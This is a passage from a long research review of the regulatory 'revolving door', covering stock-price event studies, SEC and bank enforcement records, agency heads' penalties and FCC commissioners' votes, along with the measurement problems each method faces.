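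Shive and Forster also found that in the quarter after the hire, the company-specific part of the stock's volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average level. Companies also borrowed less and paid smaller dividends, and those with ex-regulators on staff were more likely to have a chief risk officer. None of this happened when a company hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it. Fines and other public enforcement showed little sign of easing in the two years before and after the hire. Shive and Forster therefore favor the expertise explanation, that companies hire regulators to learn how to manage risk, perhaps at the regulator's urging. They could see only public enforcement, and they conclude only that any trade in favors "is not flagrant".

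### Ties that shareholders do not profit from

An event study measures gains to shareholders, but the benefits of a tie may go to someone else. Akin, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Political Connections and Informed Trading*, found a likely case in the 2008 bank rescue, which Geithner later took over. Their data cover 225 listed banks that received rescue money and the 1,062 members of their boards. They call a board member connected if that person had earlier worked for a financial regulator, the Treasury or Congress, and a bank connected if it had at least one such member.

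Akin and colleagues studied board members' purchases of their own bank's shares between Lehman's collapse and the announcement of that bank's rescue. At connected banks, but not at unconnected ones, heavier buying was associated with higher abnormal returns in the five days after the announcement. Within a connected bank, former officials' purchases predicted the return, but their colleagues' purchases did not. Former officials' purchases did not predict returns in calm periods or at other moments of crisis.

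The researchers then used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the amount each bank had asked for, which the Treasury had never published. The share of its request that a bank received strongly predicted the rise in its stock. A larger share was also associated with more buying beforehand, but only at connected banks. Neither the amount requested nor the amount received predicted anything on its own. One plausible explanation is that someone in government told former colleagues how generous the rescue would be. Akin and colleagues never observed such a conversation, though, and their evidence consists of trades that are hard to explain without one.

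Connected banks as a group earned no higher returns than unconnected ones when their individual rescues became public. An ordinary event study, which tests only whether connected banks' shares did better, would therefore have missed the pattern.

A tie to government can also lose its value or become a burden. Li (2022), in *Connections as Liabilities*, studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies during the anticorruption campaign that began in late 2012, in which the authorities demoted, investigated or dismissed some 1.3 million officials. The study compares the accounts of companies that had a former official among their directors or senior executives with those of companies that had none, rather than measuring stock price changes on announcement days. The connected companies had not done worse before the campaign, but once it was under way they did worse by roughly 0.6 to 1.9 percent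 on several measures of profit. Li puts the loss at about $2.2 million a year for a company of average size.

The damage seems to have come through lenders and investors. Banks lent 24.5 percent less to companies with former officials than to others, and stock analysts wrote about them more negatively across more than a million reports. Li found that the loss of subsidies, tax breaks or cheap land was not the main cause. Every company that employed a former official suffered, including those not involved in any scandal.

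Even without a purge as extreme as China's, investors value a company's tie to an official according to who is in power and how that person regards the company. A former employee in office is an asset under a friendly government and can be a liability under a hostile one, so gains and losses may nearly cancel out in an average over several administrations.

### From a price to an official's conduct

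Luechinger and Moser say that their results do not prove wrongdoing by any appointee, since investors may be right on average and wrong about the individual. They also write that it is hard to think of a reason for the gains other than conflicts of interest, but investors also learn from a nomination what the president intends. If a president who wants more ships nominates a shipbuilder's executive, the shipbuilder's stock should rise even if the new official avoids every decision that touches the old firm. The placebo dates do not rule out this explanation, because investors learn of the president's intentions from the nomination itself. The test on close competitors helps only where the competitors would profit from the same policy, and two contractors that sell different weapons may not.

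Evidence on what officials did after their appointment has to come from other sources, and it does not always agree with the stock price reaction. Luechinger and Moser's published version reports that ties also raised the volume of defense contracts, though that kind of evidence has its own difficulties. In European banking, Colonnello and colleagues found no robust relation between the share of a supervisor's board with a finance background and either the growth of the banks it oversaw or their capital, which absorbs losses. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and the only weakly significant one linked former finance managers on the board to lower bank capital. Of the 41 board members with a finance background who had left office by 2019, 23 returned to the financial industry but only one to the same bank. If the former employers did receive favors, the hope of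 getting an old job back was therefore rarely the reason.

An appointment that raises a company's expected profits does not necessarily harm the public. The company's shares may rise whether investors expect the official to waive a useful safety requirement, drop a pointless one or write one that only large companies can afford to meet. Luechinger and Moser acknowledge that they measure one cost of appointing executives and leave out any benefit to the government from the executives' experience.

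A flat share price does not show that an appointment left safety oversight unchanged. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a safety decision can have little effect on profits even when the danger is large. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would have to spend $20 million to test a hazardous product thoroughly, and a friendly official lets it skip the test. The saving is 0.002 percent of the company's value, about a thousandth of an ordinary day's movement in its stock. If the product then injures people and the company does not have to pay for the harm, investors have no reason to lower the price.

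## Enforcement records

An agency's enforcement records include decisions too small to move a share price, so a researcher can use them to check whether connected firms appear less often than other firms. But the records contain only violations that somebody found and chose to pursue.

### What a count of cases measures

A company enters the enforcement statistics after three things have happened. It has broken a rule, the agency has found out, and the agency has decided to bring a case. The number of recorded cases is therefore always

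C = V × d × k,

where V is the number of violations per 100 firms, d is the share of them that the agency detects, and k is the share of detected violations that it charges. This holds by definition, whatever the officials' motives are. Usually only C is public.

Suppose that cases against connected firms fall from 10 per 100 firms to 6 in the year after an insider takes office. Before that, there were 20 violations per 100 firms, and the agency detected all of them and charged half. If the insider charges only 30 percent, the count falls to 6 and the critics are right. But the count also falls to 6 if the agency still charges half and the firms commit only 12 violations. The table shows two other ways the count could fall to 6.

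| What happened | Violations per 100 firms | Share detected | Share charged | Cases per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the insider | 20 | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| The agency charges less often | 20 | 100% | 30% | 6 |
| Firms break fewer rules | 12 | 100% | 50% | 6 |
| Staff look less hard | 20 | 60% | 50% | 6 |
| The agency charges more often and firms take fright | 10 | 100% | 60% | 6 |

In the last row, a stricter official brings fewer cases because companies commit fewer violations when enforcement is stricter. Companies did respond to enforcement after 2007, when the SEC raised its six district offices to regional rank and gave them bigger budgets and more staff. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?*, these offices then opened more cases, and companies in their areas did less earnings management, the practice of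 adjusting accounts to make profits look better. If the companies had reacted more strongly, the number of cases could eventually have dropped.

Difference-in-differences doesn't help if violations change only at connected firms, which an insider could cause. For example, a company may fix its violations quickly once its former compliance chief runs the regulator, because that official knows where to look for them.

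Case counts also change with an agency's effort, even when nobody's industry ties have changed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) compares six SEC regional offices implicated in a scandal with five that were not, from 2008 to 2013. The implicated offices more than doubled the rate at which they opened investigations of public companies. In 2025, by contrast, auditing and accounting cases fell to multiyear lows at both the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, PCAOB audit enforcement hits multiyear lows during leadership shakeups* (2026). If a study examines an insider appointed that year, the large fall in cases may have had causes other than the appointment.

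### Separating leniency from good behavior

Researchers can look at which kinds of cases an agency stops bringing. Suppose the agency had been bringing 10 cases, 4 for serious offenses and 6 for paperwork offenses. An official who stops pursuing most paperwork offenses might leave 4 serious cases and 2 minor ones, while an official who protects firms might leave 1 serious case and 5 minor ones. Both bring 6 cases, so the count can't distinguish them, but the severity of the cases can. This method needs a measure of severity that the official does not control. The size of the fine is a poor measure because it depends on how hard the agency bargained as well as how much harm the firm did.

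Fixed inspection schedules help with detection. If the law requires an inspection of every plant every 18 months, an official cannot protect a firm by skipping visits, and the number of violations per visit becomes a fairer measure. That number still depends on how closely the inspector looks.

A stronger method is to compare two supervisors who examine the same firm in turn. Many American banks with state charters alternate between federal and state examiners on a timetable that neither the bank nor the examiners choose. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two. A bank's soundness does not rise and fall with the timetable, so any difference that follows it must come from the examiners. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This is good evidence that state supervision was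 more lenient, but the rotation does not separate the effect of ties to the banks from the effects of differences in pay, training and local politics.

Researchers can also start from known violations. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) did this for the SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Most of these accountants used to work at one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most public companies. A reviewer who came from Deloitte may therefore be checking accounts that Deloitte has already approved. Kubic and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to collect the career histories of more than 250 accountants, and linked them to over 19,000 reviews. They then picked out the filings that companies later had to correct. Each of these contained an error, so the researchers could check whether the SEC's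 team had caught it.

Teams with no connected reviewer caught the error 32 percent of the time. Teams that included one caught it 16 to 19 percent of the time, depending on team size, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. That is a drop of 40 to 50 percent, larger than the roughly 30 percent in the 2024 working paper. The connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong. When they did ask about those parts, their comments were less likely to lead the company to correct them.

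The sample probably understates the problem because it contains only errors that somebody eventually found. Connected teams miss more errors, so more of the errors they miss are likely to be absent from the sample.

These reviewers had not worked for the companies whose accounts they checked, and Toynbee stresses in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that they had no financial incentive or continuing relationship with the company or its auditor. That is hard to reconcile with favor trading but fits well with a shared outlook, since someone who learned at Deloitte what normal accounts look like will tend to find the accounts of Deloitte's clients normal. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded, as one would expect of a professional habit. The SEC seems to guard against the problem only briefly,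 because a reviewer's chance of being on the review of a former employer's client rose from 3 percent in the first year to 25 percent by the second.

### SEC lawyers and their next jobs

Most enforcement studies examine officials who are leaving government. The most detailed of these, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), follows the lawyers who argued the SEC's cases in court. It covers civil cases over accounting misrepresentation that the agency filed between 1990 and 2007. The researchers used court dockets to match 336 lawyers to 284 cases, then traced the lawyers' careers. By the end of the period, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 (31 percent) had joined private law firms, and 37 had left for other employers.

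The researchers did not treat a courtroom win as a sign of toughness, because 93 percent of the cases settled and a settlement can result from a hard line or a soft one. They used three other measures:

- the damages that the SEC collected
- whether the lawyer also referred the case to the Justice Department for criminal proceedings
- whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally

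Charging a chief executive is risky for a lawyer who wants a private job, because it antagonizes influential people and because individuals tend to fight harder than companies do.

Lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in the cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures. The pattern became clearer when deHaan and colleagues ranked law firms by how many SEC cases they had defended. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of this ranking, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile won 28 percent higher damages, and were 6.8 percent more likely to trigger criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to charge the chief executive. The main support for the expertise explanation is that the firms that rely on SEC defense work, which would gain the most from a friendly official, hired the tougher lawyers.

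Talent could produce the same pattern without any change in effort, since good lawyers win more and get better offers. The result held when DeHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience and modeled each lawyer's chance of leaving. They add that the public gets tougher cases either way. The distinction still matters for policy. If the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder, banning such jobs would weaken enforcement by the lawyers the SEC already has. If talent alone explains the pattern, a ban would mainly affect whom the SEC can recruit.

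Some of the results fit favor trading. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were softer on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many SEC alumni. In both situations, an employer may value contacts more than courtroom skill. But these two results came from six such tests, each with several outcomes, and most of the others supported the expertise explanation. With that many comparisons, one or two will look significant by chance.

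DeHaan and colleagues also ran a smaller test on lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms. Across 195 lawyer-case pairs, they found no systematic difference between these lawyers and the rest. The test bears directly on insiders entering office, but the sample is small and includes only cases the SEC had decided to file.

By contrast, Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, found that federal criminal prosecutors who left for private practice had treated corporate defendants more leniently than those who stayed. The study covered prosecutors who handled corporate cases from 2001 onward, and the difference was clearest when a large law firm was on the other side. Miller and Curry reason that a prosecutor who hopes to join such a firm benefits from a reputation for being reasonable in negotiations. Justice Department guidance leaves plenty of room for that motive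 to affect decisions, because it gives prosecutors unusual latitude in corporate cases, with ten extra factors to weigh.

A single career cannot show whether the prospect of an industry job makes prosecutors tougher or more lenient. Michael Loucks, a federal prosecutor in Boston, won a record $2.3 billion settlement from the drug company Pfizer and later defended drug companies at the law firm Skadden, Arps. The settlement may have been the best way to show future employers his skill, but a critic could also argue that an even tougher prosecutor would have gone to trial.

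Staff lawyers may be the wrong people to study. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research on staff departures inconclusive and focus instead on the heads of the SEC's divisions, whom the agency increasingly recruits from the private sector. Several layers of supervisors review a staff lawyer's work, and a division head who discourages a whole category of cases would affect departing and remaining lawyers equally, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect.

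### When a private job becomes less valuable

A study that sorts officials by their later jobs compares different people, who may have differed all along. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) instead examines how officials behaved when a change in the law made leaving government less attractive.

US law bars senior federal officials from contacting their old agency on a new employer's behalf for a year after they leave. Seniority depends on basic pay, with a cutoff of $172,400 in 2021, so an official who hopes for a lobbying job has a reason to stay just below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained payroll records for 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 and found unusual clusters of salaries just under the cutoff at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 percent of the staff at those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up $6,400 on average, or 7.4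 percent of average pay. In an earlier draft from the same year, the figures were 13 agencies and 32 percent, so the size of the clusters is less certain than their existence.

The SEC provides the clearest test because some of its senior staff had been exempt from the restriction. The Office of Government Ethics (2014) revoked the exemption, and the restriction took effect for them in April 2014, according to Government Executive's *SEC's Revolving Door To Turn A Little Slower* (2014). SEC salaries began to cluster below the salary threshold only from that year. SEC attorneys above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just worsened, also increased their enforcement activity compared with other SEC attorneys.

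This result bears on the dispute over whether the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient or strict. The restriction made such a job worth less. If officials had been enforcing strictly to impress employers, the restriction should have made them more lenient. They became stricter, which implies that the hope of a job had been making them more lenient.

The comparison group's behavior may also have changed, however. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that officials approaching the line accepted fewer promotions. Drexel LeBow's *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* reports that SEC attorneys pursue more severe cases and more aggressive settlements when a promotion would bring a bigger raise. After 2014, attorneys just below the line had a new reason to turn down promotions, and so perhaps less reason to work hard for them. If their enforcement weakened, the gap between the groups would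 have widened even with no change among attorneys above the line.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also fitted a model to their estimates to compare policies. In their ProMarket summary, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, they calculate that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent, because officials could still avoid the ban by staying below the threshold that triggers it. Doubling the chance that the agency catches and reprimands a lenient official would cut leniency by 50 percent, but would shrink the supply of recruits by 4.1 percent. These simulated results depend on the model's assumptions about why people enter government.

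### The heads of agencies

Agency leaders set priorities, and many of them come from business. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) covers the leaders of 50 US agencies that issued fines between 2000 and 2022, including the Food and Drug Administration, the FTC and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) summarizes the same project and puts the number of leaders at about 500.

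The 2024 draft also gives a sample of 1,338 "top federal regulators". Fifty agencies over 23 years have only 1,150 years of leadership in total, and the average leader stayed for about four, so 1,338 different people could not have headed them one at a time. The figure probably counts each person once for every year in the post. The amount of independent information is then closer to the number of different people.

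To trace careers, the researchers took names from the Congressional Directory and appointment dates from congressional and presidential documents. They got résumés up to the appointment from transcripts of Senate nomination hearings. For later jobs, and for leaders who had no hearing, they searched BoardEx (a database of company directors), LinkedIn, Wikipedia and company websites. They left out acting heads who served less than six months. On average, leaders had spent 13.4 years in the private sector and 16 in government before taking the post at age 54.

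Penalties came from Violation Tracker, a database run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, which held 538,514 federal enforcement actions worth $863 billion. Duchin and Wang assigned each penalty to whoever headed the agency on its date. They then estimated

log(1 + penalties) = β × D + agency effect + year effect + controls.

D is 1 for a revolving-door head and 0 for any other. The agency effect accounts for permanent differences between agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency fining more often than the Federal Maritime Commission. The year effect accounts for anything that affected all agencies at once, such as a recession. The controls are the head's age, sex and party. β is the remaining difference between revolving-door heads and other heads at the same agency, after allowing for the year.

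| Yearly outcome | Estimate of β | Standard error | Implied increase | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of enforcement actions | 0.422 | 0.132 | 53% | 18% to 98% |
| Total penalties in dollars | 1.768 | 0.566 | 486% | 93% to about 1,700% |

Revolving-door heads thus presided over more cases and far larger penalties, the opposite of what a simple theory of regulatory capture predicts. But the penalty estimate deserves much less weight because it is sensitive to years with no penalties. It uses the logarithm of 1 plus the dollar amount, which is 0 in at least a quarter of the observations. In the median year penalties came to $2.3 million, which has a logarithm of about 14.6. If revolving-door heads moved 12 percent of years from no penalties to $2.3 million, and penalties in every other year stayed the same, the average logarithm would rise by about 1.75, which is the whole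 estimate. The increase in the number of actions is less sensitive to this problem and is the more reliable result.

The definition of a revolving-door head causes more trouble for studying insiders who enter office. Duchin and Wang require at least six consecutive months of private work both before and after the post. About 69 percent of heads had worked in the private sector beforehand, but only 48 percent met both conditions. If those averages cover the same people, then 21 percent had a private past and did not return, and they make up about 40 percent of the comparison group. The estimate therefore measures the combined effect of private work before and after the post, and cannot separate the effect of a head's past from that of their prospects. The two are also correlated, since heads with a private past had about 3.5 times the odds of moving to the private sector afterward.

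Classifying agency heads by the jobs they took later also leaves the direction of cause unclear. A head who imposed record fines may get job offers because of them, and would then count as a revolving-door head.

Private-sector experience does not necessarily mean experience in the regulated industry. Before taking office, 42 percent of the agency heads had practiced law privately, 22 percent had been corporate executives and 21 percent had been consultants, and these groups can overlap. The estimates also combine all of an agency's penalties without showing who paid them, so a head who doubled fines on everyone except a former employer would look like a strict regulator.

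Controlling for agency and year does not separate the effect of a new head from the effect of new priorities that arrive at the same time. This is a concern because moves between government and business were about twice as likely in years when the presidency changed parties. Big cases take years, so a penalty imposed under a new head may come from a case that began under the previous one. Agencies that always had the same kind of head contribute nothing to the comparison, such as the Department of Energy and the Federal Communications Commission, which had only revolving-door heads. The share of revolving-door heads was 97 percent at the SEC and 75 percent at the FTC, so the estimates draw on the FTC.

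Duchin and Wang explain their results partly by what they call bureaucratic capital. An agency head who enforces more and writes more complicated rules makes knowledge of the agency more valuable to companies that must deal with it. On this view, heavy fines can help a regulator's career as well as light ones, and more enforcement is not necessarily better enforcement. Their results are strong enough to reject the idea that agencies led by people with business careers generally go easy on companies, but they provide little evidence about whether those agencies favor particular companies.

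### Directors with a background in finance

Blann (2023), in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*, looked only at what officials had done before they arrived. The directors of the SEC's regional offices oversee most of its investigations. Using SEC press releases, Blann found that fewer than 20 percent of them had worked in finance or accounting. Offices got such directors at different times, so Blann could compare an office before and after the change with offices that had no change at that time.

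In the January 2026 revision, directors with financial experience open 62 percent more investigations, or four to five extra per office each year. An earlier version, which Blann described in a summary for Duke University, measured the chance that a given company would face an investigation. That chance rose by 1.2 percentage points from a baseline of 4.2 percent, or about 29 percent. The size of the effect depends on the method, though the two figures also measure different things.

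Other results suggest that skill explains the effect. It was stronger at companies with complicated finances. Financial directors opened more investigations of fraud and disclosure but not detectably more of technical legal matters, and they finished investigations faster. Blann counted investigations, so the data reflect an earlier decision than the filed cases in deHaan and colleagues' study. However, Blann did not test whether the directors spared former employers, and having worked in accounting is a much looser tie than having worked at the company under investigation.

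### Bank examiners and insurance commissioners

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, assembled career histories of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking website. The data run from 1988 to 2013, according to Chicago Booth. About 10 percent of the people in the sample moved between regulators and industry each year, and that flow had doubled since the financial crisis, as Cochrane (2014) noted.

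Duchin and Wang, reviewing this work, report that more examiners left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If examiners were being lenient to get jobs, one might expect more of them to leave when enforcement was slack. Duchin and Wang also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found that states with stricter bank supervisors lost more of them. Both results fit the expertise explanation, but neither shows that the stricter examiners are the ones hired. Banks in trouble with regulators need people who understand the rules, and may hire whoever is available, strict or lenient.

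Seru told Chicago Booth that banks might also be hiring away the most capable regulators to weaken oversight. That would harm the public even if regulators never made a lenient decision. General demand for labor matters too, since regulators tended to move to industry when the economy was booming, according to PBS. The sample may exaggerate movement, because people who post a résumé online are more likely than others to be looking for a new job.

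Evidence from insurance regulation points the other way. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2020) studied the US state commissioners who check whether insurers can pay their claims. According to Duchin and Wang's summary, it found that commissioners who later moved into the private sector were more lenient. Because the study compares people who left with people who did not, it faces the objection that Kalmenovitz and colleagues raise against all such studies: companies may seek out commissioners who were friendly to business from the start.

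### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree partly because they cover different firms. Blann, like Duchin and Wang, looked at enforcement as a whole and found more of it under people with private-sector experience. Kubic and colleagues looked at firms connected to a particular reviewer and found less. The same official could enforce more overall but less against connected firms.

If an agency brings cases against 20 percent of 100 firms each year, a skilled insider might raise the rate to 25 percent for the 95 unconnected firms and let it fall to 10 percent for the 5 connected ones. The expected total would rise from 20 cases to 24.25. A study of the total would show a 21 percent rise in enforcement, while a study of connected firms would show that their rate had halved. The net effect depends on how concentrated the industry is. With only five firms, two of them connected, the same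 insider would lower the expected total by 5 percent.

Employers also want different things from officials. A law firm that specializes in SEC cases may value courtroom skill, and deHaan and colleagues found the toughest enforcement among lawyers who went to such firms. A large firm that negotiates criminal settlements may prefer someone its clients can deal with, which is how Miller and Curry interpret the leniency they found. A regulator who serves on a company's board while still in office has no future employer to impress, and the company already has a claim on the regulator's loyalty. Heese (2022), whom Duchin and Wang cite, found fewer enforcement actions against German companies after they appointed sitting regulators to their boards. These contrasts support Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), who object in *Leave the Door Open?* to treating the revolving door as a single practice.

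The findings of deHaan and colleagues and those of Kalmenovitz and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because both studied SEC attorneys. They may have measured different things, since a lawyer building a reputation might bring fewer cases and win more from each. The studies also cover different periods, before and after the financial crisis and the scrutiny it brought to the SEC. And while deHaan and colleagues asked whether lawyers who eventually left were tougher than their colleagues, Kalmenovitz and colleagues asked whether attorneys became tougher when leaving lost some of its appeal. Talented lawyers could win the biggest settlements and still be a little more cautious than they would have been with no private job in view. On the narrower question of incentives, the change in the law provides better evidence, despite the doubt about its comparison group.

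### Cases that leave no record

Enforcement rates leave out cases that an agency never opened. DeHaan and colleagues lacked data on how the SEC picks its targets, so they looked at cases with heavy press coverage, where the agency had less freedom to do nothing, and found no sign of leniency. Miller and Curry's source, the Corporate Prosecution Registry, also omits cases in which prosecutors declined to charge a company and pursued an individual instead. These studies are therefore least able to detect the strongest favor an official can do for a firm, which is to not pursue it at all.

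Violation Tracker also excludes penalties under $5,000 and actions with no dollar penalty, such as warnings, so an agency that replaced every small fine with a warning letter would seem to have stopped enforcing the rules in those cases. Whether the change is lenient depends on whether firms fix the problem after they get the letter. If they do, the letter saves time for both the agency and the firm. Kubic and colleagues avoided this gap in the data by counting the questions and comments that reviewers sent to companies, most of which never lead to a penalty.

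Enforcement records don't show how much an agency conceded in a settlement. Violation Tracker uses the final negotiated penalty. If staff propose $50 million and an insider settles for $5 million, the database shows one case with a $5 million penalty, just as it would for a small offense punished in full. An official can also move a dispute out of court into the agency's own administrative process. DeHaan and colleagues could not identify the SEC lawyers who worked on those cases, because no public docket names them. Fewer recorded fines may therefore mean only that disputes were resolved less publicly. Emery and Faccio found fewer fines after companies hired former regulators, but only at firms already prone to cheating.

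Researchers can recover part of this hidden activity through freedom-of-information requests, as Blann did with investigation records. Even those records begin only when someone opens a file. Harry Markopolos gave the SEC detailed evidence of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, but the agency did not open a formal investigation for almost a decade. Markopolos blamed staff who had never worked in finance.

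## Votes, permits and other decisions by named officials

Enforcement files rarely show which official decided not to pursue a complaint. But commissioners' votes and patent examiners' rulings are recorded by name, so researchers can look up each official's career and compare insiders with outsiders who worked in the same agency in the same years. A new president's priorities or a budget cut affects both groups, so researchers are less likely to mistake either for the effect of an insider.

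### Who decides which case

Suppose a permit office approves 90 percent of simple applications and 40 percent of difficult ones, whoever handles them. If 80 percent of an insider's applications are simple, the insider's overall approval rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent. An outsider with equal numbers of simple and difficult applications approves 65 percent. The insider looks more lenient by 15 points, although both officials would judge any given application the same way. This can happen whenever managers match applications to officials or officials choose their own.

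Random assignment solves this problem because, over many cases, every official gets about the same mix. A fixed rotation, like the one between state and federal bank examiners, has much the same effect.

Random assignment does not show whether a connected firm succeeds because of its tie or because its applications are good. Suppose an examiner who later joined a firm had granted 75 percent of that firm's applications and 60 percent of everyone else's. Other examiners granted 68 percent of the same firm's applications and 62 percent of the rest. The firm's ordinary advantage is therefore 6 points, and its future employee's extra leniency is

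(75 − 60) − (68 − 62) = 9 points.

With thousands of officials and firms, a regression makes all these subtractions at once:

G = official effect + firm effect + year effect + β × T + e.

G is 1 if the official granted the application and 0 if not. The official effect accounts for officials who are lenient with all firms, and the firm effect accounts for firms that do well with all officials. T is 1 if this official has a tie to this firm, so β measures the extra leniency officials show firms they have ties to.

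Commissions avoid the assignment problem because all members vote on the same matters. But a commission has only a few members, and presidents choose them partly for their views.

### Broadcasters on the FCC

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American radio, television, satellite, cable and telephone services. Its commissioners decide by vote, and the companies it regulates have sometimes tried to influence them. Between 1957 and 1960, a House subcommittee investigated suspicions that applicants for television licenses had improperly contacted commissioners during deliberations, and that some commissioners had accepted favors in return for votes. According to *Regulating the Regulators*, a history of the inquiry, two commissioners and a White House aide lost their jobs.

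Gormley (1979) tested whether having worked in broadcasting affected commissioners' votes. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that decisions favorable to broadcasters increased when people moved from the industry to the commission. Katic's 2015 dissertation, *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, describes Gormley's effect as smaller. Commissioners with broadcasting experience voted somewhat more often for the industry, but their political ideology seemed to matter more than their earlier jobs.

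Cohen (1986) extended this work by following commissioners into and out of the agency. According to Emery and Faccio, Cohen found that industry background was unimportant in explaining votes. Katic reports that commissioners who left for industry jobs had supported the industry less beforehand, the opposite of what critics of the revolving door would expect. Emery and Faccio group Cohen's study with those that fit the expertise explanation.

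If Cohen is right that commissioners who later took industry jobs were less supportive of the industry, those later jobs can't explain why Cohen found a weaker effect of past jobs than Gormley did. People who come from broadcasting may be more likely to return there, so Gormley could have attributed an effect of future jobs to past ones. But that would have made former broadcasters look tougher on the industry than their background alone made them, and correcting for it should have strengthened Gormley's result.

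Ideology is a better candidate. A president who wants light regulation has reason to appoint both broadcasters and people who share that view, so the estimate for broadcasting experience will depend on how a researcher controls for ideology. The timing of appointments may also matter. Katic studied the careers of commissioners at 17 federal agencies between 1887 and 2000 and argues that agencies recruit from industry when they need its support or knowledge. If so, insiders would arrive in unusual periods, and studies of different periods might get different results.

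The number of people is probably the most serious problem. Seven commissioners who each cast 500 votes produce 3,500 votes, but two votes by the same person reflect the same habits and convictions. If each commissioner casts m votes and the correlation between any two of them is r, the votes contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent votes, where n is the total. With r = 0.1, the 3,500 votes are worth only 3,500 / 50.9, or about 69. If two of the seven are insiders, their 1,000 votes are worth about 20 and the outsiders' 2,500 about 49. The difference between the two groups' support for industry would then have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and only a gap of around 26 points would be statistically significant. Collecting more votes from the same seven people would hardly help. Two studies that found "somewhat more" support and no important effect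 could therefore both be consistent with the same modest bias.

Past employment is also an imperfect measure of what commissioners believe. Katic reports that in Makkai and Braithwaite's (1992) study of inspectors, those who identified with the industry rated it more favorably, while having passed through the revolving door made no difference by itself. This supports the part of the shared-outlook explanation that says outlook affects decisions. But past employment is a poor guide to outlook, since some former broadcasters may dislike their old employers and some lifelong officials may admire the industry.

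### Future jobs and missing comparisons

Cohen's finding about future jobs conflicts with the theory in Spiller (1990) that regulators answer to both Congress and the industry, and that the industry rewards them with later jobs. Under that theory, the prospect of a job should make a commissioner more supportive of the industry. Quirk (1981) is closer to Cohen, finding in interviews with 50 senior officials at four US agencies that hopes of an industry career made regulators more aggressive. Officials have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way, so interviews are weaker evidence than votes.

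Many more commissioners leave for industry than come from it. Katic cites Eckert (1981), who found that about 21 percent of the members of three federal commissions had come from the related private sector and about 51 percent took jobs there afterward. At the FCC, moves to industry have since become so common that they are hard to study, because researchers have almost nobody to compare those commissioners with. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes such moves, looked at the last seven commissioners to leave, going back to the early 2000s, and found that they had taken board seats and senior advisory roles in the industry.

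Individual cases cannot fill this gap. In 2011 FCC Commissioner Meredith Baker voted to let the cable company Comcast buy NBCUniversal, then left for a job there a few months later. The commission approved the merger four to one, so it would have passed without Baker's vote. KUNC's *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless* (2011), a commentary that condemns the lax rules on such moves, also describes one that helped the public. Former commissioner Kenneth Cox joined the telephone company MCI, where his knowledge of the federal bureaucracy helped the company provide evidence for the antitrust case that broke up AT&T.

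A newer study examines what commissioners say instead of how they vote. NewsLab reports that its researchers analyzed 7,530 speeches and statements by FCC commissioners from 1994 to 2017 and found that both party and a revolving-door background were associated with the topics commissioners discussed. Speeches have an advantage over votes because each commissioner chooses what to talk about. But talking about a topic is very different from deciding in a company's favor. The researchers also counted commissioners as revolvers whether they worked in industry before or after their time in office, so the result cannot separate the outlook that insiders bring with them from the job hopes of commissioners about to leave.

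### Votes that conceal disagreement

Most FCC decisions are unanimous. Across 28 years of final orders, commissioners of the same party differed greatly in how often they dissented, and these personal tendencies explained dissent better than party did. Unanimous votes show no difference between insiders and outsiders, so including many of them makes any difference look small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are contested, and insiders side with the industry in 60 percent of those while outsiders do so in 40 percent. The gap is 20 points in contested cases but 2 points across all 1,000. Restricting the study to contested cases gives the larger figure, but it leaves out any bias in cases where an insider persuaded the whole commission, because those votes were unanimous.

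Much is also decided before the commissioners vote. On December 13, 1972, for example, the FCC had 59 items on its agenda. The staff had recommended a decision on every one, and the commissioners discussed only 28. When a majority accepted a recommendation, it also adopted the opinion the staff had drafted. A researcher who credits the commissioners with all 59 decisions would mostly be measuring the work of staff members, whose careers may be quite different from the commissioners'. A chair who keeps a proposal off the agenda affects the outcome without voting. The House inquiry of the 1950s concerned private contacts during deliberations, which a tally of votes would not have revealed.

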